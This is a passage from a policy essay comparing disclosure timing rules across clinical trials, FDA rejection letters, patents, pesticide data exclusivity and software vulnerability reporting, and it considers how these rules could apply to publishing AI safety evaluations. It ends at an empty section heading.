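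A deferral initially lets the sponsor delay registering the trial, publishing the results and offering to share them with participants. The sponsor can renew it for 30 months at a time, up to ten years from the end of the trial. Registration is normally due after the first 30 months even if the results stay secret.

Phase 1 trials that involve only healthy volunteers automatically get a first deferral of 30 months. The sponsor can request two more 30-month periods in the letter that accompanies its original application, so it may secure seven and a half years of secrecy about the results before the first volunteer takes a dose. The Health Research Authority will normally grant such a request on commercial grounds unless the circumstances are exceptional, for example if the sponsor has already made the summary results public. The same applies to a request for a final period that brings the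 total to ten years.

The HRA argues that early drug development is commercially sensitive and that the sensitivity often outlasts 30 months. This is plausible for a drug that takes a decade to develop. But volunteers also have an interest in publication. The HRA defines a phase 1 trial as one where the researchers know of no evidence that the product is likely to benefit the participants, so volunteers mostly contribute knowledge. If the drug makes them ill, people considering a trial of a related drug may have to wait years to read about it. The HRA asks sponsors to thank participants and tell them when to expect the results, but this doesn't shorten the wait.

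During the deferral the sponsor should publish a minimal record on a public registry, within 90 days of approval and before recruiting anybody. The record should contain:

- the registry number and the trial's official identifier;
- the names and addresses of the sponsor and the chief investigator;
- the ethics committee's decision and its date;
- the nature of the trial, for example a comparison of two formulations in 24 healthy volunteers;
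- the start and end dates of the trial and of recruitment;
- the justification for the deferral.

The list does not name the drug, but an outsider can still count a company's hidden trials, see when each one ended, and ask for the results when the deferral expires.

The deferral moves with the trial's end date. In the HRA's example, a trial due to end on 1 June 2027 has a deferral until 1 December 2029, but if the sponsor changes the end date to 1 January 2028, the deferral runs to 1 July 2030. Trials overrun for good reasons, and a sponsor would rarely prolong one just to postpone publication. But because the deferral is counted from the end of the trial, a ten-year deferral on a long trial can expire much more than ten years after a volunteer was harmed.

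The differences between the three systems are easiest to see with two hypothetical trials that both end on 1 June 2027. One is a phase 1 trial in healthy adults. The other is a phase 3 trial of a drug not yet approved anywhere, and it is assumed to reach primary completion on the same day.

| | Phase 1, healthy adults | Phase 3, unapproved drug |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No duty to post results | 1 June 2028, or almost 1 June 2030 with a late certification |
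| European Union | 1 December 2029 | 1 June 2028 |
| Britain | 1 December 2029, or up to 1 June 2037 with every extension | 1 June 2028, unless the HRA accepts an unusual case for deferral |

The American system allows the longest routine delay for trials after phase 1 and requires no results at all from phase 1 trials. The public therefore eventually learns more about phase 1 trials in Britain, even with a ten-year wait. Britain also sets a firm maximum delay, which American chemicals law lacks. The weakness of the British system is that a sponsor of phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers can obtain most of the ten years without giving reasons specific to its drug.

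Publishing a company's test data does not necessarily give competitors its full commercial benefit, because data exclusivity can stop them from relying on the data even when they can read it.

### How many sponsors meet the deadlines

An end date only helps if sponsors publish when it arrives, and many do not. The best recent evidence comes from the first study of compliance on CTIS, which its lead author, Bruckner, describes in *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*. Using data from November 2025, the team checked whether and when sponsors had posted complete results for the first 234 phase 2 to 4 trials whose results were due.

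| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete results on time | 116 | 50% |
| Complete results, but late | 20 | 9% |
| Incomplete or missing results | 98 | 42% |

Bruckner describes the 98 trials as having no substantive results, which is slightly too harsh. According to a letter to EMA's management board from Health Action International (2026) and 19 other organisations, 47 of the trials had no scientific results document. Another 47 had a document that lacked the number of participants, complete data for the main outcomes, or both. The remaining four had full scientific results and lacked only the lay summary that the law also requires.

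The 47 deficient documents are the most worrying finding, because a simple count of uploads would have treated them as successes. In some, the sponsor wrote that it was still analysing the results or had never analysed them. In others, the key outcomes were redacted or it was unclear whether anyone had taken part. The researchers checked only two of the 24 items the law requires, so the true rate of compliance is probably lower than 50%. The data company Citeline pointed out this limit. It sells compliance services to sponsors and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the researchers also acknowledge that they checked only two items.

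The sample is too small to compare companies with universities, and it consists of the earliest trials to finish under a new system. The registry holds more than 8,400 phase 2 to 4 trials, most of which are still running or ended recently, and later sponsors may do better as they learn the rules. The problem was not confined to a few countries with weak regulators. Spain's agency was responsible for 52 of the trials, more than any other, and TranspariMED's *European health groups demand action on missing clinical trial results* lists 11 of these with no results, nine with key data missing and six that were late.

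National authorities can punish sponsors that fail to publish trial results but have not yet done so. Health Action International's *Clinical Trial Regulation in Europe* (2022) found that regulators in seven large EU countries could fine sponsors up to €250,000, though only for trials that began after January 2022. As of mid-2026, Citeline knew of no sanctions for results missing from CTIS.

The regulators replied to the health groups on 2 July 2026 in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). They described compliance and the quality of results as a responsibility shared by EMA, the European Commission and the member states. They had added direct emails to sponsors and a way for national authorities to track missing results, and they promised to include the number of trials with results in their quarterly reports by the end of 2026. The health groups had also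 asked for a system to check the contents of uploaded documents and for compliance data on the registry itself, but the regulators did not commit to either. Reminders will help sponsors who forgot to submit results, but they won't stop sponsors from uploading empty documents, which will go unnoticed unless somebody reads them.

Older research suggests that sustained pressure can work. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that 49.5% of the 7,274 trials with results due on the EU's previous registry had reported them. Commercial sponsors had reported results for 68.1% of their trials, and universities and other non-commercial sponsors for 11.0%. The researchers published the figures on a regularly updated public website that named each sponsor. Health Action International credits later efforts by EMA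 and some national agencies with raising reporting rates on that registry.

The 49.5% rate is not directly comparable with the nearly identical rate on CTIS, because the two studies measured different things. Goldacre and colleagues counted any trial with posted results, even if they were late. By that measure the CTIS rate would be much higher, since sponsors had uploaded some kind of scientific document for 187 of the 234 trials (80%). However, CTIS accepts a PDF, while the previous registry required sponsors to enter results in a structured form, which makes an empty submission harder. EMA plans to require structured numerical results in future but, according to Bruckner, has given no date.

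Goldacre and colleagues also found that 29.4% of the trials marked as finished had no completion date, so nobody could tell whether their results were overdue. Every reporting deadline runs from an event that the sponsor records, and a sponsor that leaves the date blank may escape the deadline.

Compliance in the United States is harder to measure, partly because American law exempts many trials and, at least in 2018, the registry had no field to identify those that had to report. This makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a trial has broken the rules. Two early cohort studies cited by Goldacre and colleagues found that only about one trial in five complied, but both predate the first results due under the 2016 regulation.

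British sponsors were also far from full compliance when the new rules began. In April 2026, the Health Research Authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* reported that, for two thirds of the studies completed in 2023, sponsors had either not published the results or not told the HRA that they had. Some may have published without telling the HRA, so the share of studies with unpublished results is probably below two thirds.

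### The lorcainide trial

A trial from around 1980 shows why leaving results unpublished can matter. Doctors at the time believed that drugs which suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would also prevent deaths. John Hampton and colleagues tested one such drug, lorcainide, by randomly assigning patients to receive either the drug or a placebo within an hour of admission. The trial was designed to measure heart rhythms, and lorcainide did suppress irregular heartbeats. But 9 of the 48 patients who received it died, compared with 1 of the 47 who received the placebo, according to Hampton's later account in the James Lind Library, a collection on the history of medical testing.

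If the drug had no effect on deaths, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than two trials in a hundred. The researchers nevertheless attributed it to chance because deaths were not an outcome they had set out to study, the overall death rate was about what they had expected, and they saw no pattern in the causes. Hampton wrote in 2015 that, in retrospect, it seems likely the drug had an effect, though one still cannot be certain.

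The researchers who tested lorcainide sent their paper to *The Lancet* and then to two or three cardiology journals, all of which rejected it immediately. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons unrelated to the trial, and the researchers moved on to other work. They remembered the study during a coffee break in 1993 and got it published that year, after adding the words "publication bias" to its title. People often mistakenly cite the case as an example of a company hiding bad results. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, praised the researchers for publishing the trial and urged care in assigning blame for unpublished trials.

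The delay mattered because doctors kept giving similar drugs to heart attack patients throughout the 1980s. A 1988 review of 14 trials found that the odds of early death were about a third higher among patients who received such drugs, although the difference could have been chance. A 1989 review found a clear increase, and large trials confirmed the danger at about the same time. Hampton thinks the lorcainide results would have strengthened the early reviews. He also cites research suggesting that pooling trial results as they appeared could have prevented tens of thousands of early deaths.

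One missing paper does not account for that figure. Chalmers pointed out that the reviews of the late 1980s already showed the drugs were likely to be lethal, even without the lorcainide trial, and doctors went on using them. A trial with ten deaths might not have persuaded anyone by itself, but it would have been useful to anyone combining the evidence.

The example also shows how the length of a delay matters. Results held back for three years from 1980 would have appeared in 1983, when they could still have prompted someone to look for the same pattern in other trials. A seven-year delay would have ended in 1987, just in time for the first review, and a ten-year delay in 1990, after the large trials had settled the question. The British rules would probably not have allowed such a long deferral for a trial in heart attack patients, but they do allow it for early trials of a drug that may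 have the same dangers as other drugs.

Registries solve the problem that kept the lorcainide results hidden, because a sponsor can post results there without persuading a journal to publish them. The American regulation also requires a table of deaths from any cause in each arm, so researchers must report deaths even if they think they are a coincidence. Under the American rules, results are due sooner if a sponsor withdraws its application for a drug. The HRA's guidance has no equivalent, so a British deferral could continue after the company has abandoned the drug, when the commercial reason for secrecy is usually weaker and the safety findings may still matter to people taking similar drugs.

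### The FDA's rejection letters

Results posted by a sponsor don't include the regulator's assessment of them. When the FDA decides it cannot approve a drug in its present form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For decades the agency generally treated these letters as confidential, so the public learned of a rejection only if the company disclosed it.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), by FDA researchers led by Peter Lurie, examined all 61 applications for which the agency's drug centre first issued a letter declining approval between August 2008 and June 2013. The researchers divided each letter into separate statements about problems with the application and looked for matching statements in the company's press release.

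RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported that the press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements, or 14%. Companies disclosed 30 of 191 statements about efficacy (16%) and 22 of 150 about safety (15%). They issued no press release for 18% of the letters, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). Seven letters raised higher death rates among participants, but only one press release mentioned the higher rates, according to the medical journal publisher AJMC.

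A company might reasonably leave a minor fault in its manufacturing records out of a short press release, so a low match is not always evidence of concealment. The omission of six warnings about deaths is harder to excuse. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later FDA study, suggests that such omissions continued. It examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to begin a review. Applicants had disclosed the existence of 16 of the letters, and 35 of the 644 reasons they contained.

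These comparisons were possible only because the authors worked at the FDA and could read both the originals and the press releases. An outsider who saw only the press releases could not have known what was missing. This is a strong argument for having the regulator publish the original, at least when the company has an obvious interest in how the public understands it.

The FDA first considered publishing the letters in 2010, when an internal task force proposed it. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential information, and the agency did not act. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, giving a more practical reason for not publishing them, which was that redacting them would have taken too many staff. Delay can make redaction easier, since old letters probably contain less information that is still sensitive, but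 someone still has to read each one.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about applications from 2020 to 2024. That September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release future ones promptly after sending them. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but leave the company's name. The agency argued that publishing the letters would help other developers avoid common mistakes, inform patients and doctors, and push companies to give investors a complete account.

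In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, asking the agency to involve companies before each release of letters and to redact confidential information fully. The FDA stopped releasing letters that month but confirmed this only in July, as Fierce Biotech (2026) reported. Days later, on 10 July, the agency posted 14 more. Companies are better placed than officials to spot trade secrets, so advance notice seems reasonable, provided that they get a short, fixed period to respond and cannot delay a letter by not replying.

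A more basic objection is that the FDA may lack the authority to publish letters about unapproved drugs. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that doing so violates the agency's own regulations and the law on how agencies make decisions, according to RAPS. Under those regulations, even the existence of a marketing application has long been presumed confidential. A company can therefore keep secret that the FDA is considering its drug, leaving the public without the basic record it would need to ask about the outcome. The FDA has proposed a rule to end that presumption, and in April its then commissioner, Marty Makary, asked Congress to authorise publication explicitly.

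Makary has since left the agency. Liu (2026) reported on 12 November, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the releases seemed to have stopped again. The FDA promised to publish "promptly" without specifying a number of days, so outsiders have had to infer each pause from the absence of new letters, whereas they can see when a trial sponsor misses a legal deadline.

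## Patents and data exclusivity as payment for disclosure

Drug sponsors gain little by publishing their results early, so many delay as long as the law allows. Patent law gives inventors a temporary right to stop others from using an invention in exchange for publishing it. American pesticide law made a similar exchange with manufacturers over their safety tests, which are closer to AI evaluations than inventions are.

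### The patent bargain

American law requires a patent application to describe the invention in "full, clear, concise and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could make and use it. Patent offices normally publish the application 18 months after filing, often before deciding whether to grant the patent. If an inventor files on 1 January 2027, anyone can read the description from July 2028, but the patent can last until the start of 2047, 20 years after filing. For more than 18 years, competitors can study the invention and try to improve on it, but they need permission to use it.

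A patent lets its holder exclude competitors even when they know how the invention works, which is why the law can require disclosure so early. When a chemical manufacturer's confidentiality claim expires, by contrast, the company loses its secret and its protection at the same time, so it has good reason to resist an expiry date.

Inventors still risk giving away the secret without getting a patent, because the patent office can refuse an application after publishing it. An applicant who expects a refusal can keep the invention secret by withdrawing before the 18 months are up. In the United States, an inventor who gets the patent can seek royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant, if the patent's claims are substantially the same as those in the published application.

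The United States adopted 18-month publication later than most countries. Before then, its patent office kept applications secret until it granted them, which took an average of about three and a half years in 2000, and it never published those that failed. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 applied the 18-month rule to applications filed from 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose the bill, warning that it would harm small inventors. As a compromise, Congress let applicants keep their applications secret until grant if they gave up foreign patents on the same invention.

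### How inventors and rivals responded

Few inventors chose to keep their patent applications secret until grant. Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde studied 1.81 million applications filed between 1996 and 2005 that had led to patents by mid-2012. About half of the applicants were also seeking foreign patents and could not opt out of publication before grant. Among those who could, roughly 15% chose secrecy. Hegde's business school, NYU Stern, announced in 2015 that 93% of applicants had chosen to publish before grant, but that figure includes applicants who had no choice.

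Small American inventors, whom the compromise was meant to help, chose secrecy about as often as large companies (16.9% against 16.4%). Inventors also did not reserve secrecy for their best ideas. Among patents filed in 2001, those kept secret until grant received an average of 7.8 citations from later patents over ten years, compared with 11.0 for patents whose owners could have chosen secrecy but didn't.

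Some inventors may have published without thinking about it. The patent law blog Written Description (2012) pointed out that applicants have to request secrecy when they file, and that small inventors may be less likely to know this. The study also covers only people who had already decided to seek a patent, so it can't show how many inventors avoided the patent system to keep a trade secret.

The 1999 Act also let economists measure how earlier publication affected everyone else. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (*Patent Publication and Innovation*, 2022) studied 316,563 American applications filed between 1998 and 2003, each with a European "twin" for the same invention. Europe had long published applications at 18 months, so the Act changed when the American document appeared but not the European one. They compared the citations each twin received before and after the change.

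After the Act, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents in the ten years after publication, and the first few citations arrived 25 to 29% sooner. Patents that had been almost identical became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors were duplicating less of each other's work. Companies in fields where patents had taken longest to appear gained the most from earlier publication. A company one standard deviation more exposed to the change, or about 16 months' earlier publication, increased its research spending by 4%.

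Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, since an inventor may cite a patent without learning anything from it. The fall in duplication is easier to interpret. It may mean only that inventors found out sooner who was working on what, which they could learn even from a badly written patent. The economists' method probably understates the benefit, because anyone who had already read the European version of a patent gained nothing from the American one.

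### Doubts about what readers learn

*The Disclosure Function of the Patent System (or Lack Thereof)* (Roin, 2005) argued that patent disclosures contribute little to the spread of research knowledge. Sceptics say that much of the information is available elsewhere, and that patent lawyers try to reveal as little as possible. They add that inventors have a legal reason not to read other people's patents, because a company that knew about a patent may pay more for infringing it.

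Ouellette (2012), in *Do Patents Disclose Useful Information?*, tested these claims by surveying nanotechnology researchers. The results, which Ouellette summarised for IPWatchdog (2013), support only part of the sceptics' case. Only three of the 211 respondents avoided patents because of liability, but just 38% of those who read patents thought they could reproduce the inventions from the descriptions. Ouellette concluded that patents contain useful technical information and that better enforcement would make them more useful.

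Chemists seem to have a similar view. Resende Ferreira, Ricetto and colleagues (2022), in *Patents, what are they good for?*, surveyed 421 chemistry researchers in Brazil and found that 42.8% consulted patents. Of those who did, 92.2% considered them a relevant source, although respondents also criticised their technical detail. Both surveys asked for opinions. A stricter test would be to give researchers a patent and see whether they could make the invention work.

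Weak checking probably explains some of the poor descriptions. Patent examiners have little time, and Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that they often focus on whether an invention is new and neglect the quality of its description. In *Examining Patent Disclosures*, Ouellette and Reinecke (2026) argue that examiners therefore grant some patents that lack the promised teaching, and that these patents can block later inventors who do the real work. In those cases the public grants exclusive rights without receiving the disclosure meant to justify them. European trial sponsors take advantage of similarly weak checking when they upload empty results documents.

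Ouellette proposed requiring patent holders to answer good-faith questions from skilled researchers who are trying to reproduce an invention. The people who need the information could then test it, and examiners would not have to repeat every experiment. Timing is a separate problem. Written Description argued that even an 18-month delay limits what researchers can learn about the newest technology.

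### What compulsory secrecy cost

The American government can also stop an inventor from disclosing an invention. The US patent office must issue a secrecy order when the head of an interested government agency decides that publication would damage national security (USPTO 2025). While the order lasts, the office will neither publish the application nor grant the patent. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent.

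*Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how officials screen patent applications against a classified list of sensitive subjects. The last version released without heavy redactions dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical weapons, so some inventors would have had little reason to expect a secrecy order. Inventors can seek compensation, but a 1980 congressional report called this right "more illusory than real".

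In peacetime a secrecy order lasts one year, and to renew it an agency must say that the national interest still requires secrecy. Agencies almost always renew their orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* gives the patent office's figures for fiscal years 2020 to 2024.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In effect at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
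| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

In each of these years, fewer than one order in a hundred ended. Many may still have been justified, but nobody outside the government can check. A short expiry date evidently does little when an official can easily renew the order and there is no limit on its total length. Most of the orders cover inventions that the government made or paid for. Private inventors received 76 orders over the five years, and none in 2024.

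The best evidence on the harm done by patent secrecy comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders, covering roughly one application in 25. It cancelled nearly all of them at once on 30 November 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) used the mass cancellation to compare the effects of long and short periods of secrecy. An application filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months.

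Companies that had received many orders in a field were less likely to patent there after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. Gross can't tell how much of the effect came from companies inventing less and how much from their not applying for patents, but large companies would probably have reacted more if the change had mainly been in legal strategy.

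Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the words from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant.

Other inventors lost time as well. Among patents from companies without wartime research contracts, Gross compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and year. Relative to the ordinary patents, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than secret patents filed in 1940. The gap appeared mainly in inventions that followed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on work, and finds no sign that people permanently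 forgot the secret inventions. Patents didn't have to list citations until 1947, so the data omit the earliest follow-on work, though this should affect secret and ordinary patents alike.

The policy also seems to have achieved its purpose. New technical terms from secret patents were rare in books until 1945, then their use jumped. The harm was large partly because companies also lost their patents, and often their sales, while the orders lasted. Gross's results therefore don't measure the harm from delaying a report alone.

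### Safety data under pesticide law

Pesticide law applied the idea of exclusive rights to test results. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with EPA and submit tests of its effects on health and the environment. The pesticide manufacturer Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its test data by the early 1980s. A second company selling the same chemical could avoid the expense of testing if EPA let it rely on the first company's results.

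Data exclusivity prevents this for a time. Congress introduced it for pesticides in 1978, with two stages:

- For ten years, EPA could not use the data on a new active ingredient to register a rival's product unless the original company agreed.
- Until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a rival could rely on them if it offered to pay. If the two could not agree on a price, either could ask for binding arbitration, and an original company that refused to take part lost its right to payment.

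If a company submitted tests of a new ingredient in March 1980, rivals needed its permission to rely on the data until March 1990 and had to offer compensation until March 1995. After that, anyone could rely on the data for free.

Congress let the public obtain health, safety and environmental data on request without waiting for either date, even when the data contained trade secrets. EPA still had to withhold manufacturing processes and some details of inactive ingredients, unless disclosure was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It also could not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent, because an American exclusive right is of little use against a company that takes the data to a regulator abroad.

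European medicines law also combines disclosure with exclusivity. *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU* (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023) describes how the EU's medicines agency generally refused requests for companies' test data until 2010, then began to release the data, and from 2015 had a policy of publishing clinical reports on newly authorised drugs. Companies can black out commercial secrets if the agency accepts their reasons, and separate exclusivity rules limit how competitors can use the data.

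### When disclosure becomes a taking

Monsanto sued EPA over the 1978 rules. It argued that the government was taking its property without the compensation the Constitution requires by releasing Monsanto's data or using them for a rival. The trial court agreed and blocked the rules. It thought the public could get all the reassurance it needed from EPA's decision to register a product, without seeing the data.

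In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed most of this. The justices accepted that a trade secret can be property and that disclosure destroys its value as property, even if the owner can still use the information. But they held that whether disclosure is a taking depends on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. Because Congress had changed the rules in 1972 and again in 1978, the answer depended on when the company had submitted them.

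| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise that EPA would keep safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA had to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets, if it agreed that they were | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could release most health and safety data at any time | No |

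For the data submitted after 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Monsanto had known the terms and submitted the data anyway in order to sell its products. A company that does this can't claim a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The justices noted that Monsanto's continued submissions suggested registration was worth accepting those terms. They left it to Congress to decide how much of the data the public should see.

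Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data, arguing that disclosing them to the public would be a taking too. The majority answered that pesticides had long been a public concern, so a company should have foreseen that the government might want to publish the data.

Even where disclosure is a taking, the government can still disclose the data if it pays compensation. The justices lifted the ban on the 1978 rules because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. A legislature that promises secrecy and later allows disclosure may therefore owe companies money, which is a good reason to write the release date into the law before they submit data. It should also be careful with general assurances of confidentiality, since those created the takings problem for the data from 1972 to 1978.

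### What an AI developer could receive

AI developers would get little from patents or data exclusivity. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped testers find a way into a computer network. Anybody can read the report and act on it without infringing a patent. Competitors would gain little from citing it to a regulator. Companies selling the same pesticide can rely on the same toxicity tests, but different developers' models behave differently, so a good result for one is poor evidence that another is safe.

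The main exception is a company that builds a product on somebody else's model, much as some pesticide firms buy an active ingredient and mix it into a finished product. If a regulator required safety evidence for each product, the company would want to cite the original developer's tests, and the developer could charge for them. But a developer that sells access to its model can already include that charge in the price. The right to charge for tests would matter more for models that developers give away, though anyone who retrains such a model may change its behaviour enough to make the old tests unreliable.

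Developers have other reasons to avoid publishing. A report could help people suing the company, show attackers where a model is weak, or give competitors a testing method that took years to develop. Exclusive rights won't deter attackers, so that danger has to be handled through the timing and detail of publication. Payment could address the concerns about lawsuits and competitors.

A legislature could limit the damages a developer pays for a danger that it disclosed promptly. This would remove a deterrent to disclosure, because anyone the model later harms can use a written finding as evidence that engineers knew about the danger. But victims would pay for the disclosure by receiving less compensation. A developer might also find it cheaper to publish a warning than to fix the problem, particularly if users can do little to protect themselves.

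A narrower rule could stop people from using the published report as an admission of fault while letting them prove the danger in other ways. That seems more reasonable, although it still takes evidence away from people who may struggle to get it elsewhere. The protection should at least end if the developer fails to act on the finding within a fixed time. To qualify, developers should also have to publish all their results from the relevant tests. Otherwise, they could disclose only the findings most likely to lead to a lawsuit.

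**Exclusivity over test suites.** A test suite is a set of tasks and a method for scoring the answers. A competitor can use the suite, unlike the results, directly on its own model, so exclusive rights to it could have some value. But the public benefits when every developer runs the best available test for a dangerous ability. Ten years of exclusive use would let one company deny that test to the others, and would make the companies' models harder to compare.

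The second stage of the pesticide scheme is more suitable because competitors could use a published test suite immediately if they offered to pay, with an arbitrator to settle the price. The fee would still discourage some use, and it would be hard to collect. EPA knew which studies a pesticide company relied on because the company had to cite them, but outsiders can't see which tests a developer runs privately. Unlike an invention, a test can also become less useful once it is published, because a model trained on its questions may learn the answers without becoming any safer.

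A government could make publication a condition of selling a model, as the US government did with pesticides. This costs taxpayers little beyond the regulator's work. It also has the clearest legal support, because a developer that applied for permission on known terms would be in much the same position as Monsanto after 1978. The reasoning less clearly covers developers who could already sell their models freely. They could argue that the government had taken away a freedom and was offering it back in exchange for publication.

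Making market access conditional on publication would also require a regulator willing to refuse permission, and refusing it over a missing report would be difficult once many people depended on a product. The condition would not cover models that a developer used only inside the company. Governments could start by requiring publication from developers that want to sell to public agencies, which would be easier to enforce but would affect only those developers.

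A more basic objection to all three payments is that companies shouldn't have to be paid to warn people about dangers they have created. An inventor who keeps a new machine in a workshop usually harms nobody, so society has to offer something to learn how it works. A developer that releases a model it knows to be dangerous exposes other people to a risk they have a claim to be told about. Paying for warnings could also encourage developers to hold them back until the terms improved.

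Pesticide law is more consistent with this objection than it first appears. Exclusivity and compensation protected manufacturers when rivals relied on their data. The law provided no separate compensation for letting the public read the data, because that was a condition of registration.

The best argument for paying for disclosure is that a duty to disclose is hard to enforce when only the developer knows what it found. Rewards might bring out information that a threat of punishment would not. The argument is strongest for work that goes beyond a developer's legal duties, such as building a test suite that other companies can use, or investigating a near miss it did not have to report. Competitors who use the test suite could reasonably contribute to its cost. There is much less reason to pay for the results of a test the law already requires.

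## Publication deadlines for software vulnerabilities

A duty to disclose is easier to enforce when somebody outside the company already knows the secret. This is common in software security, where independent researchers find many of the flaws. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately to the vendor, and it usually stays secret for weeks or months, whereas chemical companies and some British trial sponsors can get ten years of secrecy.

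### Google's 90-day rule

Google's Project Zero is a team of security researchers who look for flaws in widely used products, including Google's own. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch after Project Zero privately reported a flaw. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, to give users time to install the patch. Otherwise, it published on day 90. The team adopted this policy in 2021 and announced a replacement in November 2026.

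A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days, with a possible grace period of three.

Suppose Project Zero reported a flaw on 1 March 2026, so that the 90 days ended on 30 May.

| What happens next | Details published |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a patch on 17 April | 17 May |
| The vendor gets a grace period and releases a patch on 10 June | 29 June |
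| The vendor has no patch by 30 May and doesn't expect one within two weeks | 30 May |
| Attackers are already using the flaw, and the vendor has no patch by 8 March | 8 March |

Longer extensions were rare. In an FAQ last updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) counts ten in 2,103 cases. The longest delay was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. By contrast, American agencies renew almost all their patent secrecy orders.

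### Why vendors meet the deadline

For more than a decade before they set deadlines, Project Zero's researchers let vendors choose when the details came out. Many fixes took over six months, and vendors never fixed some flaws. Project Zero calls only this older practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", but many people also use the term for disclosure with a deadline. Under a deadline, a slow vendor can't prolong the secret, because the researcher has the details and can publish without permission. A vendor that misses the deadline has to explain to customers why a published flaw has no patch. In contrast, a chemical company keeps its secret longer if EPA falls behind on its reviews.

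By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws to vendors with a 90-day deadline, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them before the team published them. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, when grace periods began, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. These figures don't show how quickly vendors would have acted without a deadline. Project Zero also mentions one vendor that responded 40% faster over seven years and another that doubled the frequency of its security updates. However, it chose those examples, and the vendors may have improved for other reasons.

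Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of publication more directly in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of flaws, and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public. At any moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was almost two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws. People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so some of the difference may have other causes. The study also measured the effect of publication itself, whereas a deadline works mostly through the threat of publication.

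Publication can also help attackers, particularly when users have no patch to install. Project Zero replies that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws makes little difference in the short term. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build an attack from one of the team's reports could probably find other flaws to use. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. This assessment is the team's own, and it depends on few flaws being published unfixed and on attacks being expensive to develop.

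### Announcing a flaw before describing it

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The announcement names the vendor and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but it contains no technical details.

The announcement was mainly meant to help companies whose products contain other companies' components. Willis (2025) explained that a chip maker may have a fix ready before phone makers that use the chip have added it to their software. A phone maker that knows about the report can ask for the fix. Willis argued that attackers learn little from the announcement, because any moderately complex system has flaws. The product names in the entries are also broad, such as "Windows" or "Image Codecs".

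On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 44 open reports that were still within their deadlines, 33 of them about Apple products. Another six were overdue, of which four concerned Google's Pixel phones, one its Android operating system and one a Samsung product. Google had known about the oldest two for more than seven months. Project Zero's 2025 list shows that Google also took about 200 days to fix three flaws reported in June of that year.

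Ian McKellar, commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), objected that Google benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products, so it must hold itself to the same standard. The list lets outsiders check whether it does, and the results so far are rather embarrassing for Google.

The trial has been less useful for tracking whether fixes reach users. Project Zero's 2026 list has a column for the date the first known user's device was protected, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

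### More flaws than maintainers can fix

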